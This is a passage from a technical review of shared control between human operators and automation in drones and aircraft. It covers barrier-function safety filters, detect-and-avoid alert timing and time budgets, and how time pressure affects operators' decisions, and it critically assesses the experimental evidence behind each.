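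Some pilots "did not notice" the assistant was there, while others complained that it was "completely invisible". About half agreed that flying alone gave them more freedom, yet 85% preferred to land with help. Nearly a fifth disliked the automatic descent close to the platform, and some of them wanted to keep control of the throttle so that they could adjust the drone's position. Blending commands can override pilots without their knowledge, which leaves them unable to object. In this experiment the assistant and the pilot were nearly always aiming for the same platform, so unnoticed help did little harm. In the delivery flight, an assistant that mistook the garden for the goal could keep pulling the drone down while the operator was trying to hold it away from the child.

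Pilots also became faster and less careful over the ten assisted landings, and some called themselves "reckless". The average error rose from 0.08 to 0.11 metres, and four of the five failed landings came in the last four attempts. Backman and colleagues suggest that people may have enjoyed testing the assistant when little was at stake.

In the group's earlier simulator study, *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020), 33 participants were neutral about trusting an assistant that helped inconsistently and sometimes acted forcefully on a wrong guess. More accurate guesses seem to have fixed much of this problem. A follow-up, *From Novice to Skilled* (2023), extends the approach to missions with several tasks and adds communication with the pilot.

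### A filter that acts near the boundary

A safety filter passes on the pilot's command unchanged as long as the aircraft will stay in a safe set, meaning the positions and speeds from which it can still avoid danger. If the command would take the aircraft out of that set, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the aircraft inside, and it can do this without an estimate of the pilot's goal.

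Many filters describe the safe set with a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The safety margin may shrink, but the allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the boundary. The filter picks the command closest to the pilot's among those that meet this condition.

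Suppose a drone flies at 12 metres per second straight towards a geofence and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 144 / 8 = 18 metres. The designer can define h as the distance to the fence minus the stopping distance. At 50 metres from the fence, h is 32 metres and the pilot can do anything the motors allow. At 18 metres, h is zero and the filter must brake fully, whatever the pilot commands.

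A filter that did not intervene until exactly 18 metres would go from no braking to full braking at once. The constant γ makes the change more gradual. For this drone, the inequality limits acceleration towards the fence to 4 × (γh/12 − 1). With γ set to 4 per second, a drone still flying at 12 metres per second has the following limits.

| Distance to fence | h | Limit on acceleration | If the pilot holds the speed at 12 m/s |
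|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 6 m | 4 m/s² | The filter changes nothing |
| 21 m | 3 m | 0 | The filter changes nothing, but would block any speeding up |
| 19.5 m | 1.5 m | −2 m/s² | The filter brakes at half strength |
| 18 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | The filter brakes fully |

A larger γ would let the pilot hold this speed until closer to 18 metres, but the braking would be more abrupt. A pilot who needed one second to react would have to decide to brake at 30 metres. The filter therefore lets people fly safely where their own reactions would be too slow.

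The filter preserves the pilot's choices within the permitted area, but someone else placed the fence, chose γ and estimated how well the drone brakes. If the fence surrounds a hospital, the filter stops even a drone carrying blood to that hospital. A pilot with a good reason to cross the fence can't do so by steering and needs a way to move it.

### Barrier functions in flight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a filter of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, with a human pilot on board. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

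An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it has no direct equivalent of stopping distance. The software instead uses a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it began that turn immediately. The smallest margin along that path becomes h, provided the turn also ends in a safe state. The software then blends the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a weight of e^(−βh), where β is a constant. The backup's weight is 5% when βh is 3 and rises to 100% at the boundary, where h is 0.

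This method blends the pilot's commands with the machine's, but the weighting depends on the distance to danger, so the software does not have to infer what the pilot is trying to do. It also avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step.

The team flew 14 test points in September 2024, and the system passed all of them. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between the two. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to try to exceed a limit of 4 g, four times the normal force of gravity. The aircraft responded with a slight delay, so the measured force went over the limit, but only by fractions of a g.

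One aim of the altitude test was to leave the pilot with partial control at all times. The formula does that everywhere except on the boundary, where the pilot's command has no weight. The flights show that the filter can enforce a limit even when the pilot is determined to cross it, but they did not test whether pilots make better or worse decisions with it. In preliminary work with a piloted quadrotor, the same approach brought the drone to a stop from more than 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a geofence.

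A filter can also leave the final decision to the pilot. In *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Yang and Khurshid (2019) pushed back on the pilot's hand based on the difference between the pilot's command and the nearest safe one. Twelve people flew a simulated drone along a corridor, and the feedback made them safer and reduced their workload without making them less efficient. A follow-up, *Stable Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs via Small $L_2$ Gain* (2021), calls this haptic shared control and distinguishes it from designs in which the filter changes the command itself. With haptic shared control, the pilot feels every correction but can override it, even if that means hitting a wall.

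A system can use both a blend and a filter. Guler and colleagues placed a barrier-function filter after the blend in their robot-arm system, so the filter checked the blended command before the robot carried it out. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study, the robot spent less time too close to obstacles. Participants reported more trust and less interference than when they controlled the robot alone.

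### Non-pilots directing an AI pilot

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied a filter that changed an aircraft's route. Participants sat in a mock cabin and directed an AI pilot flying off a simulated Californian coast. They could click on a map to send the aircraft to a new point. Their task was to identify and classify ships without entering the weapon range of hostile ones. The AI pilot had four modes.

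| Mode | Response to a click | Who avoids the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Flies to the point | The participant |
| Collaborative | Flies to the point or refuses, without giving a reason | The participant |
| Collision avoidance | Flies to the point, going round danger zones | Both |
| Search optimisation | Flies to the point, and on request suggests a new search pattern for approval | The participant |

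*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* reports on 27 participants, 22 of whom had no flight experience. Each tried all four modes twice, once with ten slow ships and once with twenty faster ones, for a total of 216 trials. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* reports 28 participants and compares only the waypoint and collision-avoidance modes. The set-up and mix of participants match so closely that the two papers probably describe the same experiment, and they should not count as independent evidence.

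With few ships, the aircraft took little damage in those two modes. With many ships, damage rose in waypoint mode. The barrier-function filter usually kept damage low even then, but missions took longer. Participants were most frustrated with the collaborative mode, and in interviews they blamed the lack of explanation. In the project's slides, *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, collision avoidance is the "clear favorite" because participants felt they kept full authority over navigation.

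Strictly speaking, participants did not have full control, because the filter could alter any route they chose. Feeling in control, which psychologists measure as the sense of agency, is different from being in control. But participants could reasonably prefer the filter to a refusal, because a refusal blocked their plan, while the filter changed only how the aircraft carried it out. On the six levels of control, the filter took over some of the implementation and left the choice of destination to the person.

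The filter may have reduced participants' awareness. With many ships, 70.3% correctly answered a question about the situation in waypoint mode, but only 44.4% did in collision-avoidance mode. Awareness under high load was best in search optimisation, in which participants had to judge the software's suggestions. This evidence is limited because each participant answered only one question per trial and the questions differed. For example, one waypoint question asked how many red targets appeared, while one collision-avoidance question, which may be harder, asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships.

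The filter also failed in a few trials. When danger zones overlapped or closed in around the aircraft, no command satisfied all the inequalities at once. The AI pilot then flew on into the danger zone without warning. Participants who did not notice took the damage, and their trust fell afterwards.

The simulated aircraft carried its crew, so not all of these findings apply to drones. The failure would still occur, because conflicting inequalities have no solution wherever the operator sits. Unexplained refusals would probably still frustrate operators, since the participants worked from a map on a screen, much as a remote operator would. But remote operators may not like collision avoidance as much as the participants did, because the participants were playing people whose own safety was at stake, while a remote operator risks only the aircraft and whatever is below it. Agbeyibor and colleagues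 note that speed may sometimes matter more than the vehicle's safety on an uncrewed mission, which would make a filter that lengthens the mission less attractive. A remote operator also cannot look out of the cabin window to see what the aircraft is doing.

### Capacity for manoeuvre after a fault

An autopilot can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a damaged elevator, the surface that pitches an aircraft up or down, has lost half its effect, the autopilot moves it twice as far, and the flight may look normal until the elevator reaches its limit. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) define the remaining capacity for manoeuvre as the distance between the current control input and the most the actuator can deliver. An elevator that can move 20 degrees and is already at 15 has 5 degrees left, a quarter of its range.

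In the first design by Eraslan and colleagues, capacity determines when the pilot takes over from the autopilot. In their second, it helps the pilot adjust the autopilot, which keeps flying the aircraft. Neither design uses capacity to mix the pilot's commands with the autopilot's.

In a test of the first design, 15 people, mostly students, used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target on a laptop screen. The autopilot flew until a severe fault changed how the simulated aircraft responded. A sound then signaled the person to take over. It came at the moment of the fault in one condition, 5.5 seconds later in another, and 1.1 seconds later in the third, when a model based on capacity detected an unusually fast change.

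| Who flew after the fault | Tracking error | Bump during the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot throughout | 478 | – |
| Person, late alert | 383 | 216 |
| Person, immediate alert | 354 | 82 |
| Person, capacity-based alert | 348 | 26 |

The "bump" is the rise in error from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it. Part of the late alert's large bump comes from the faulty autopilot, which was still flying for most of the ten seconds after the fault. The immediate and capacity-based alerts led to about the same overall error, so the main gain from the capacity-based alert was a smoother transfer. With a milder fault and only three participants, the capacity-based alert had no clear advantage.

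The autopilot flying alone kept the most capacity in reserve because it did not use the controls effectively enough to correct the fault, so spare capacity alone is not a sign of good flying. The participants did not monitor capacity themselves. The researchers had worked out the time of the alert beforehand, so the test shows that the timing can help, but not that pilots could find the right moment on their own. A remote pilot would also lose time to the delay in the radio link.

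In the second test, ten of the same people supervised a simulated F-16 through two severe elevator faults. They did not steer, but used a lever to set how far the autopilot should stay from the limits of the controls. A larger margin meant that the autopilot followed its flight commands less closely. Choosing the setting is a decision on level 4 of the six levels because it balances these two goals. The people and the autopilot together did better than three autopilots working alone. But the participants had learned good settings for single faults in training, and colours on the screen showed them how serious each fault was. Software could perhaps have chosen the settings from the same information. One of the autopilots also used a fixed setting of 50, while people could choose only from 1 to 20, so the comparison does not isolate the value of human judgement.

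### Limiting the machine's share

The filters above restrain the pilot, but Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, use the same method to restrain the automation. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, in which fixed control authority and faulty sensor data together led to repeated unwanted interventions and catastrophic results.

Adjusting the software's authority during flight can prolong faulty assistance. Suppose the software gives more or less help depending on the pilot's workload, which it estimates from stick movements. If faulty assistance pushes the aircraft off course, the pilot's stick movements change, and the software updates its limits to match the disturbed flight. It may then keep allowing the help that caused the disturbance.

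Uzun and Yildiz address this by running a second simulation alongside the flight, in which a model of the pilot flies without assistance. The filter keeps the real aircraft and the pilot's workload close to this baseline, which faulty assistance cannot affect. Switching the assistance off always satisfies the constraints, so this filter cannot run out of permitted commands as the Georgia Tech filter did.

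They tested the filter on a simulated F-16 with four kinds of faulty assistance, including a command that drifted and one that worked against the pilot. Without the filter, the faults raised tracking error by 8 to 77% compared with the pilot model flying alone, while with it, error stayed within 14% of that baseline. The filter also limited the benefit of good assistance, which reduced error by 30% without the filter but only 13% with it.

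The tests used an equation in place of a human pilot. The method also assumes that the software has the pilot's intended path. That is reasonable in a tracking exercise, where the path is given. But an operator hovering over a garden may not yet have decided where to go, and the software would again have to infer the path.

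## How much time the operator has

The operator whose drone is hovering over the garden can take as long to decide as the battery allows. If a drone is flying towards another aircraft, its operator may have less than a minute to decide, and part of that time passes before anyone knows there is a problem.

A time budget compares the time available with the time required. The time available runs from when the drone's sensors detect the other aircraft until the two come too close. The time required begins with the sensor confirming that it has found an aircraft. The data then travel to the operator, who has to notice the alert, understand it, choose a manoeuvre and enter it. The command travels back, and the drone has to complete enough of the manoeuvre to get out of the way.

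slack = time available − time required

If the slack is negative, the operator cannot prevent the conflict, even with full legal authority over the flight.

Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second is heading straight towards a light aircraft flying at 50. They close at 80 metres per second, so if the drone detects the aircraft 4 kilometres away, they will collide in 50 seconds. The operator has less than 50 seconds to act, because the two aircraft will be too close to each other before they collide.

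### How close is too close

US rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft but give no distance. Detect-and-avoid software needs one. RTCA, a US body that writes technical standards for aviation, supplied a definition in its first detect-and-avoid standard, which covered large drones. Under this definition, a drone stops being well clear when three things are true at once:

- The two aircraft are within 450 feet (137 metres) of each other vertically.
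- On their current courses, they will pass within 4,000 feet (1,219 metres) of each other horizontally.
- A measure called modified tau, roughly the time to their closest approach, is 35 seconds or less.

Modified tau is (r² − D²) / (r × c), where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is their closing speed, and D is 4,000 feet. In the example, it falls to 35 seconds when the aircraft are 3.26 kilometres apart. At that point, nine seconds after detection, the drone would stop being well clear.

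That definition suits large drones with powerful radar. In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested two smaller boundaries for drones with lighter sensors. Both apply only to encounters with aircraft that have no working transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's position to others. The large boundary was partly meant to avoid setting off airliners' collision-avoidance systems, which aircraft without a working transponder cannot carry.

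Twelve military drone pilots could stay well clear whether the boundary kept a time condition or used only distance, set at 2,200 feet (671 metres) horizontally and 450 feet vertically. The distance-only boundary gave them an average of 53 seconds between the first alert and the loss of well clear, compared with 46 for the other, and NASA used it in its next study. In the example, it moves the loss of well clear from 9 seconds after detection to 42. This gives the operator 33 more seconds with the same sensor, but the aircraft may pass closer together.

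### Three alerts

The software warns the pilot in three stages. The exact timing varies a little between studies.

| Alert | Spoken message | When it appears | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | "Traffic, Monitor" | The other aircraft will pass 450 to 700 feet above or below | Watch it |
| Corrective | "Traffic, Avoid" | 55 to 60 seconds before loss of well clear | Ask air traffic control, then manoeuvre |
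| Warning | "Traffic, Maneuver Now" | 25 to 30 seconds before loss of well clear | Manoeuvre, then tell air traffic control |

Many displays also colour the headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict, so the pilot can choose a clear one. If the sensor detects the other aircraft late, the corrective alert may last only a few seconds or never appear.

Earlier alerts would give pilots more time, but the software would have to predict further ahead. According to a NASA white paper, larger thresholds may prevent more losses of well clear but can also lead pilots to make more unnecessary manoeuvres.

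### How long pilots take

Fern, Rorie and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, divided the response to an alert into eight time-stamped events. The alert appears, the pilot calls air traffic control, and the controller approves a manoeuvre. The pilot then starts entering the manoeuvre, sends a first version, and sends a final one. Finally, the alert clears and the drone completes the manoeuvre.

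Twelve military drone pilots took an average of 19 seconds after an alert to start entering a manoeuvre. Entering it took another 13 seconds with displays that suggested manoeuvres and let pilots try them out, or 22 seconds with basic displays. The average time from alert to final command was 34 seconds with the advanced displays and 42 with the basic ones. Fern and colleagues think pilots did much of their deciding while entering the manoeuvre, so it is hard to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent entering commands.

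Those pilots could get their first alert 110 seconds before the closest approach. Later NASA studies used later alerts and timed the first command instead of the final one. In one of them, pilots took about 18 seconds to respond to corrective alerts and 10 to warnings. Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, found averages of 15.7 and 8.6 seconds when each of fifteen military pilots controlled one drone. None of the 86 conflicts in that condition ended in a loss of well clear. (The same pilots also flew three and five drones at once, which slowed some responses.)

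The pilots in these studies knew that conflicts were coming. Williams (2019), in *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, tried to make conflicts less expected. Thirty-two pilots of crewed aircraft flew a simulated drone over a forest fire and photographed hot spots. Each pilot had to avoid only two aircraft, and Williams switched off the alert sound for one of these without telling the pilot.

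With sound, pilots took an average of 21 seconds from the corrective alert to the start of the manoeuvre, usually including a call to air traffic control. Without sound, they took 40 seconds. In five of the 64 encounters, the pilot never noticed the alert. All five had neither sound nor an extra alert box in the pilot's main field of view.

Williams concluded that the alert times in the standard did not need to change, but the evidence for this is mixed. Even with audible alerts and suggested manoeuvres, pilots failed to stay well clear of other aircraft in about a fifth of encounters. Some of these failures may be due to inexperience, since none of the pilots had flown a large drone before.

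### The encounter worked through

The table below applies these figures to the example, using the smaller boundary of 671 metres. The two seconds for the sensor are an assumption. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) gives a range of 0.2 to 10 seconds for a round trip over the link. The table uses 0.2 seconds for a good radio link and 10 seconds for a slow satellite link. For the pilot's time, it uses the single-drone average for a corrective alert at 4 kilometres and for a warning at 1.5 kilometres.

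The drone turns at 7 degrees per second, as in NASA's simulations, so a 90-degree turn takes 13 seconds. If the light aircraft holds its course, the drone must start this turn about 14 seconds before the loss of well clear.

| | 4 km, radio | 4 km, slow satellite link | 1.5 km, radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to loss of well clear | 41.6 s | 41.6 s | 10.4 s |
| Sensor confirms the aircraft | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
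| Link, both ways | 0.2 s | 10 s | 0.2 s |
| Pilot notices, understands, decides and commands | 15.7 s | 15.7 s | 8.6 s |
| Turn | 14 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| Slack | 9.7 s | −0.1 s | −14.4 s |

At 4 kilometres with a good radio link, an average pilot has about ten seconds to spare. This margin has to cover slower pilots too. A pilot who took 21 seconds, like Williams's pilots with sound, would have four seconds left, and one who took 40 seconds would be about 15 seconds too late.

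A ten-second delay on the satellite link leaves the operator no spare time, but most of that delay would come from processing and congestion, which engineers can reduce. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a geostationary satellite and come down again, so distance adds only about half a second to the round trip.

At 1.5 kilometres, only 10 seconds are available, but the sensor and the turn alone take 16, so even software that reacted instantly could not keep this drone well clear by turning. Climbing would be no better, because the drone in NASA's short-range study climbs at 500 feet per minute and would take 54 seconds to gain 450 feet. A small multirotor that could stop or drop quickly would have more options.

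The drone could still avoid a near mid-air collision, which NASA's short-range study defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For that, it would have to start turning about nine seconds before impact. A pilot who took 8.6 seconds would get the command to the drone about eight seconds before impact, just too late. One who took 6.7 seconds would be just in time. Onboard software could start the turn almost 17 seconds before impact. In this encounter, a person can make a difference only by being unusually fast, and being fast leaves little room for judgement. (The sums also treat any quick response as a good one, although haste can change what people decide.)

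### Pilots with short-range sensors

*UAS Pilot Performance Comparisons with Different Low Size, Weight and Power Sensor Ranges* (Monk, 2020) reports a direct test of late detection. Nine military pilots flew a simulated drone at 60 or 100 knots while other aircraft approached from ahead or the side. The slowest head-on encounters closed at 82 metres per second, almost the speed in the example.

| Sensor range | Conflicts that ended in loss of well clear |
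|---|---|
| 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km) | 72% |
| 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) | 17% |
| 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) | 3% |
| 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) | 0% |

Near mid-air collisions occurred in 3% of conflicts at each of the two shortest sensor ranges and in none at the others. Pilots responded to warnings in about seven seconds at every range where warnings came first, but at the shorter ranges this was often too slow. NASA recommended a minimum sensor range of 2.5 nautical miles and judged that pilots would probably need help from automation below that.

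These pilots also responded to corrective alerts in about ten seconds, faster than in the earlier studies. The difference may be partly an artefact, because many corrective alerts turned into warnings before a slow response could be recorded. With less time, pilots still chose the manoeuvre, but controllers had less say in it. When the first alert was corrective, pilots told air traffic control before manoeuvring in 83% of conflicts at the longest range and 62% at 2 nautical miles. At 1.5 nautical miles every conflict began with a warning, so the procedure no longer included calling first.

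### Waiting for a late pilot

If a drone can avoid traffic by itself, its software must determine how long to wait for a pilot's command that may be on the way. Acting at once gives the pilot no chance to respond, but waiting too long may cause a collision. Tabassum and Bai designed a rule for how long to wait.

They first calculated a map of waiting times. For each combination of relative position, speed and heading, a model of how the other aircraft might move estimates how long the drone can wait before it loses well clear. The calculation goes forward in one-second steps and gives the drone a choice between waiting and evading. Evading scores zero, and waiting scores

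1 − min(1,220 / h, 122 / v)

where h is the predicted horizontal miss distance and v is the vertical separation, both in metres. Waiting scores below zero only if both distances are under their limits. In most situations the resulting waiting time was between 5 and 10 seconds.

During an encounter, the drone keeps its course and waits for the pilot as long as the map allows at least four seconds and the software predicts no imminent loss of well clear. Otherwise, the onboard system takes over. If the pilot's command arrives while the drone is waiting, the software checks whether it is still safe. A safe command goes through unchanged. If the command is no longer safe, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, such as a sharper left turn, then in the other direction in the same plane, and then for any safe manoeuvre. Tabassum and Bai call this blending, by which they mean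 keeping the pilot's choice of direction where possible and changing how the drone carries it out, rather than averaging two commands.

Researchers ran 10,000 simulated encounters, using a statistical model of pilots' responses instead of human pilots. In the most realistic condition, the delay varied around a mean of about five seconds. Without the rule, the onboard system took over whenever no pilot command was available.

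The drone received 15.81% more pilot commands on average across the conditions with waiting. The onboard system overrode none of the commands that arrived, compared with about 7,600 overrides without the waiting rule when the delay varied. When the software had to replace an unsafe command, it kept the pilot's plane and direction 84% of the time and only the plane the rest of the time. There were no near mid-air collisions.

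The effect on separation was small but harder to interpret. With varying delay, fewer encounters led to a loss of well clear, yet the calculated probability of being too close rose by about a fifth. Tabassum and Bai calculate this probability from points along the flight paths, so the drones probably spent slightly longer too close, though in fewer encounters. They present it as a risk per flight hour and classify it as "remote", but they get it by dividing a share of those points by the total simulated hours. The result is not an ordinary accident rate, so it is useful for comparing the conditions but not for judging whether the system is safe.

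The gain in pilot involvement is also uncertain. The simulation recorded roughly 80 pilot commands per encounter even without the rule, so the 15.81% increase in commands does not mean that decisions increased by the same amount. The study can't show whether real pilots would notice that the software had changed their command, or whether they would choose well from information several seconds old.

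### When the drone may act alone

The first US detect-and-avoid standard assumed that the pilot would fly the avoidance manoeuvre, though the software could suggest a turn. According to Fern and colleagues, the pilot had to be able to "command, intervene, and/or reject" manoeuvres under normal conditions.

This worked less well for small drones. Monk and colleagues' study of the smaller boundaries cites a flight test in which radar and cameras together could reliably confirm an aircraft at only about one nautical mile (1.9 kilometres). They considered this distance too short for an operator to detect the conflict, choose a response and carry it out, yet they expected that any drone flying in US airspace in the near term would need a human to do this. Pilots may be willing to leave this task to automation. In Monk and colleagues' study with several drones, about 70% said they would be comfortable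 with automatic avoidance of threats that needed immediate action.

A proposed US rule for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight, known as Part 108, would go further. According to Woolpert's *Part 108*, a blog post by an aerial survey company, drones in the controlled airspace around busier airports would need onboard systems that avoid other aircraft without relying solely on the operator. The rule is not yet final. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that it was still under government review, four days before the legal deadline.

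The proposal would also change the right-of-way rules so that, in some circumstances, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. This would not apply near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. Where it did apply, some of the time pressure would move to the pilot of the crewed aircraft, who would have to spot a small drone by eye.

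In January 2026 the FAA reopened this part of the proposal for comment. Some commenters wanted every crewed aircraft at low altitude to broadcast its position. A smaller group thought more of the cost should fall on the drone side and preferred detect-and-avoid requirements. The choice affects how much time the operator has. In the NASA study of smaller boundaries, aircraft with a transponder appeared on the display up to 20 nautical miles away, and those without one up to 3.5. At 80 metres per second, that is nearly eight minutes before a collision instead of 81 seconds, a larger gain than any improvement in the operator's reactions could provide.

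### When the link fails

If the link fails completely, the pilot's command never reaches the drone, which then follows a lost-link procedure programmed before take-off. It may continue on its route, circle at a chosen point while it tries to reconnect, fly home or land. It can also avoid other aircraft if its onboard system is authorised to manoeuvre without the pilot.

Tabassum and Bai did not test this case. Under their rule, the onboard system takes over when the waiting time runs out, so the drone would not wait indefinitely. But the system would have no pilot preference to follow.

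A lost-link procedure can also become unsuitable during a flight. Suppose the delivery drone loses its link just before the traffic service closes a block of airspace for the police helicopter. If the drone is programmed to fly straight home, it may cross the closed block, and the operator can see the problem on the screen but cannot correct it.

### Decisions that belong before take-off

In the 4-kilometre encounter with a good link, the operator can still make some decisions during the flight, such as which way to turn. In the 1.5-kilometre encounter, the important decisions have to be made earlier. Somebody has to choose a sensor with enough range or keep the drone away from places where aircraft may appear without warning. Somebody also has to decide whether the software may turn without permission, how long it should wait for the pilot, and where the drone should go if the link fails.

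The operator may not make these choices. A manufacturer may set the waiting time, a regulator may set the boundary, and the delivery company may choose the sensor. The operator can still have a real say before take-off by changing the route, choosing the lost-link procedure or refusing the flight, but only if the company allows it and the planning software shows where on the route the slack would run out.

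## How time pressure changes operators' decisions

A pilot who answers an alert in eight seconds instead of sixteen may save the aircraft, but usually gains those eight seconds by spending less time thinking. On average, people make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Extra time helps most at the start of a decision. A pilot looking at a map can see where the other aircraft is within the first few seconds, but may learn nothing more in the thirtieth. So tightening a time limit can be harmless up to a point and then quite suddenly become harmful.

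People under pressure also think differently. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues list three common ways of coping: acceleration, filtering and omission. If the delivery operator has a minute to choose among three detours around the police helicopter, the operator can compare them for battery use, noise and the number of people underneath. With only fifteen seconds, the operator can read faster (acceleration), look mainly at the battery figures (filtering) or never look at the third route (omission). People tend to filter out whatever seems least important. They may also stick to a familiar method that suits the problem badly, or take the first acceptable option.

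An operator who looks only at the battery figures no longer weighs one goal against another, so such filtering removes much of the decision at level 4 of the six levels of control.

### Four modes of control

Erik Hollnagel, whose later work with David Woods contributed to the six levels, distinguished four modes in 1993 to describe how a person's control over a situation can weaken.

| Mode | How the person chooses the next action | The detour |
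|---|---|---|
| Strategic | By looking well ahead, towards higher goals | Asks whether the delivery is still worth making |
| Tactical | By a known rule or plan, looking a little ahead | Checks each route against the company's procedure |
| Opportunistic | By whatever stands out at the moment | Takes the route at the top of the list |
| Scrambled | Almost at random | Clicks on anything to stop the alarm |

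People move between modes largely according to how much time they believe they have, though their skill, the support around them and the display also matter. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues explain in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* that the process can reinforce itself. A wrong action in scrambled mode uses up time and leaves the goal further away, so the person panics more. A correct action brings the goal closer, which makes the remaining time seem longer and helps the person regain control.

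Pilots can underestimate or overestimate how much time they have. In the 4-kilometre encounter with a good radio link, the pilot has about 25 seconds to respond. A pilot who feels that only five seconds are left may take the first heading that looks clear and leave the other twenty unused. One who thinks there is a minute may still be comparing headings when it is too late to turn.

Stanton and colleagues tested the order of the modes with 24 teams of four, who ran a simulated gas network for about an hour. A researcher assigned each minute of video to a mode. Of 280 shifts between modes, 275 were between adjacent modes in the table. Teams left strategic mode 19 times and returned to it only five times. The researchers did not vary the time available, so the experiment supports the order of the modes but does not show that time drives the shifts.

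Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues varied the time available in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*. Sixteen students had 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes to repair a small airline's disrupted schedule, then rated which of Hollnagel's modes they had mostly used. Ratings were lower with 3 minutes than with 13 or 18. But the students had read Hollnagel's definitions of the modes beforehand, so some may have given the rating that seemed to fit a three-minute task.

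Some of the worst schedules came from students who had only three minutes and said they had been in tactical mode. Feigh and colleagues suggest that these students tried to plan more than the time allowed. A higher mode is therefore not always better. A pilot with ten seconds to act may do best to respond to a warning in a practised way and consider afterwards whether the flight is worthwhile.

An operator in opportunistic mode still has the authority to refuse a route or abandon a flight, but is unlikely to consider either unless the screen shows it as an option.

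### Students with two to ten seconds

In *Effect of Time Pressure and Target Uncertainty on Human Operator Performance*, Liu, Peterson and colleagues (2016) at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida studied how time pressure affects people supervising self-flying drones in a simulator. Every participant worked under all four combinations of two levels of time pressure and two levels of uncertainty about the target. Their main task was to identify targets in images, but they also had to respond to events like those on a real flight. *Effect of Time Pressure and Task Uncertainty on Human Operator Performance* (Petersen, 2010) apparently describes the same experiment, with thirty undergraduates as participants.

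Time pressure significantly affected workload ratings and performance on the side tasks, while target uncertainty affected performance on the main image task. This could mean that participants protected the main task at the expense of the side tasks, as filtering would predict. But time pressure and target uncertainty also interacted on the main task, so time pressure had some effect there too.

*Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Liu, Ghatas and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 24 students checked the work of target-recognition software. The software drew red boxes around what it classified as targets. It was right 40% of the time in some runs and 80% in others, and the researchers did not tell the students which. The students had five or ten seconds to correct the boxes and accept the image, or to reject it. If they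 did nothing, the software accepted its own boxes, much as at step 6 of the ten-step scale.

| Software reliability | Time limit | Students' accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 s | 84.9% | 2.4 s |
| 40% | 10 s | 86.0% | 2.5 s |
| 80% | 5 s | 85.5% | 2.4 s |
| 80% | 10 s | 77.8% | 2.8 s |

The shorter limit did not reduce accuracy, which averaged 85% with five seconds and 82% with ten. Liu and colleagues suggest that ten seconds was long enough for students' attention to drift. But neither limit can have put most students under much pressure, because they needed less than three seconds. Average workload was 38 out of 100 with the shorter limit and 34 with the longer one.

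Liu and colleagues report that the time limit significantly affected accuracy and that the software's reliability did not. But the sums of squares in their analysis match the average scores only if the labels of the two factors are swapped. If the labels were switched by mistake, reliability had the significant effect, and students did slightly worse with the more reliable software. Jaramillo (2011), in *The Effects of System Reliability and Task Uncertainty on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, found no significant effect of reliability on accuracy in a similar task with a five-second window, so the result is uncertain either way.

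*Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* (Xue, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) used tighter limits. Thirty students played a pilot who monitors two drones from a cockpit, keeps flight readings within range and picks out enemy aircraft on a radar screen. They had two seconds to respond when an alarm and an arrow showed them what to do, three when there was only an alarm, and four when there was neither. The researchers based these limits on people's average reaction times. Other runs had no limit.

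Under time limits, participants worked faster, made more errors and reported a higher workload, whether they used a touchscreen or ordinary controls. The error rate rose most, by 35%, on the easiest tasks. Completely missed problems made up more than half of all errors under a time limit, but there were none without one. This difference comes partly from the study's design, because a person with no deadline can notice a problem late and still fix it. Some of the significance figures for the types of error don't match their test statistics, so the breakdown is only a rough guide.

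Xue and colleagues suspect that detailed prompts increase errors under time pressure. Their experiment can't show this, because the prompts always came with the two-second limit. (Controllers in other work have asked for bare advice when they are busy.)

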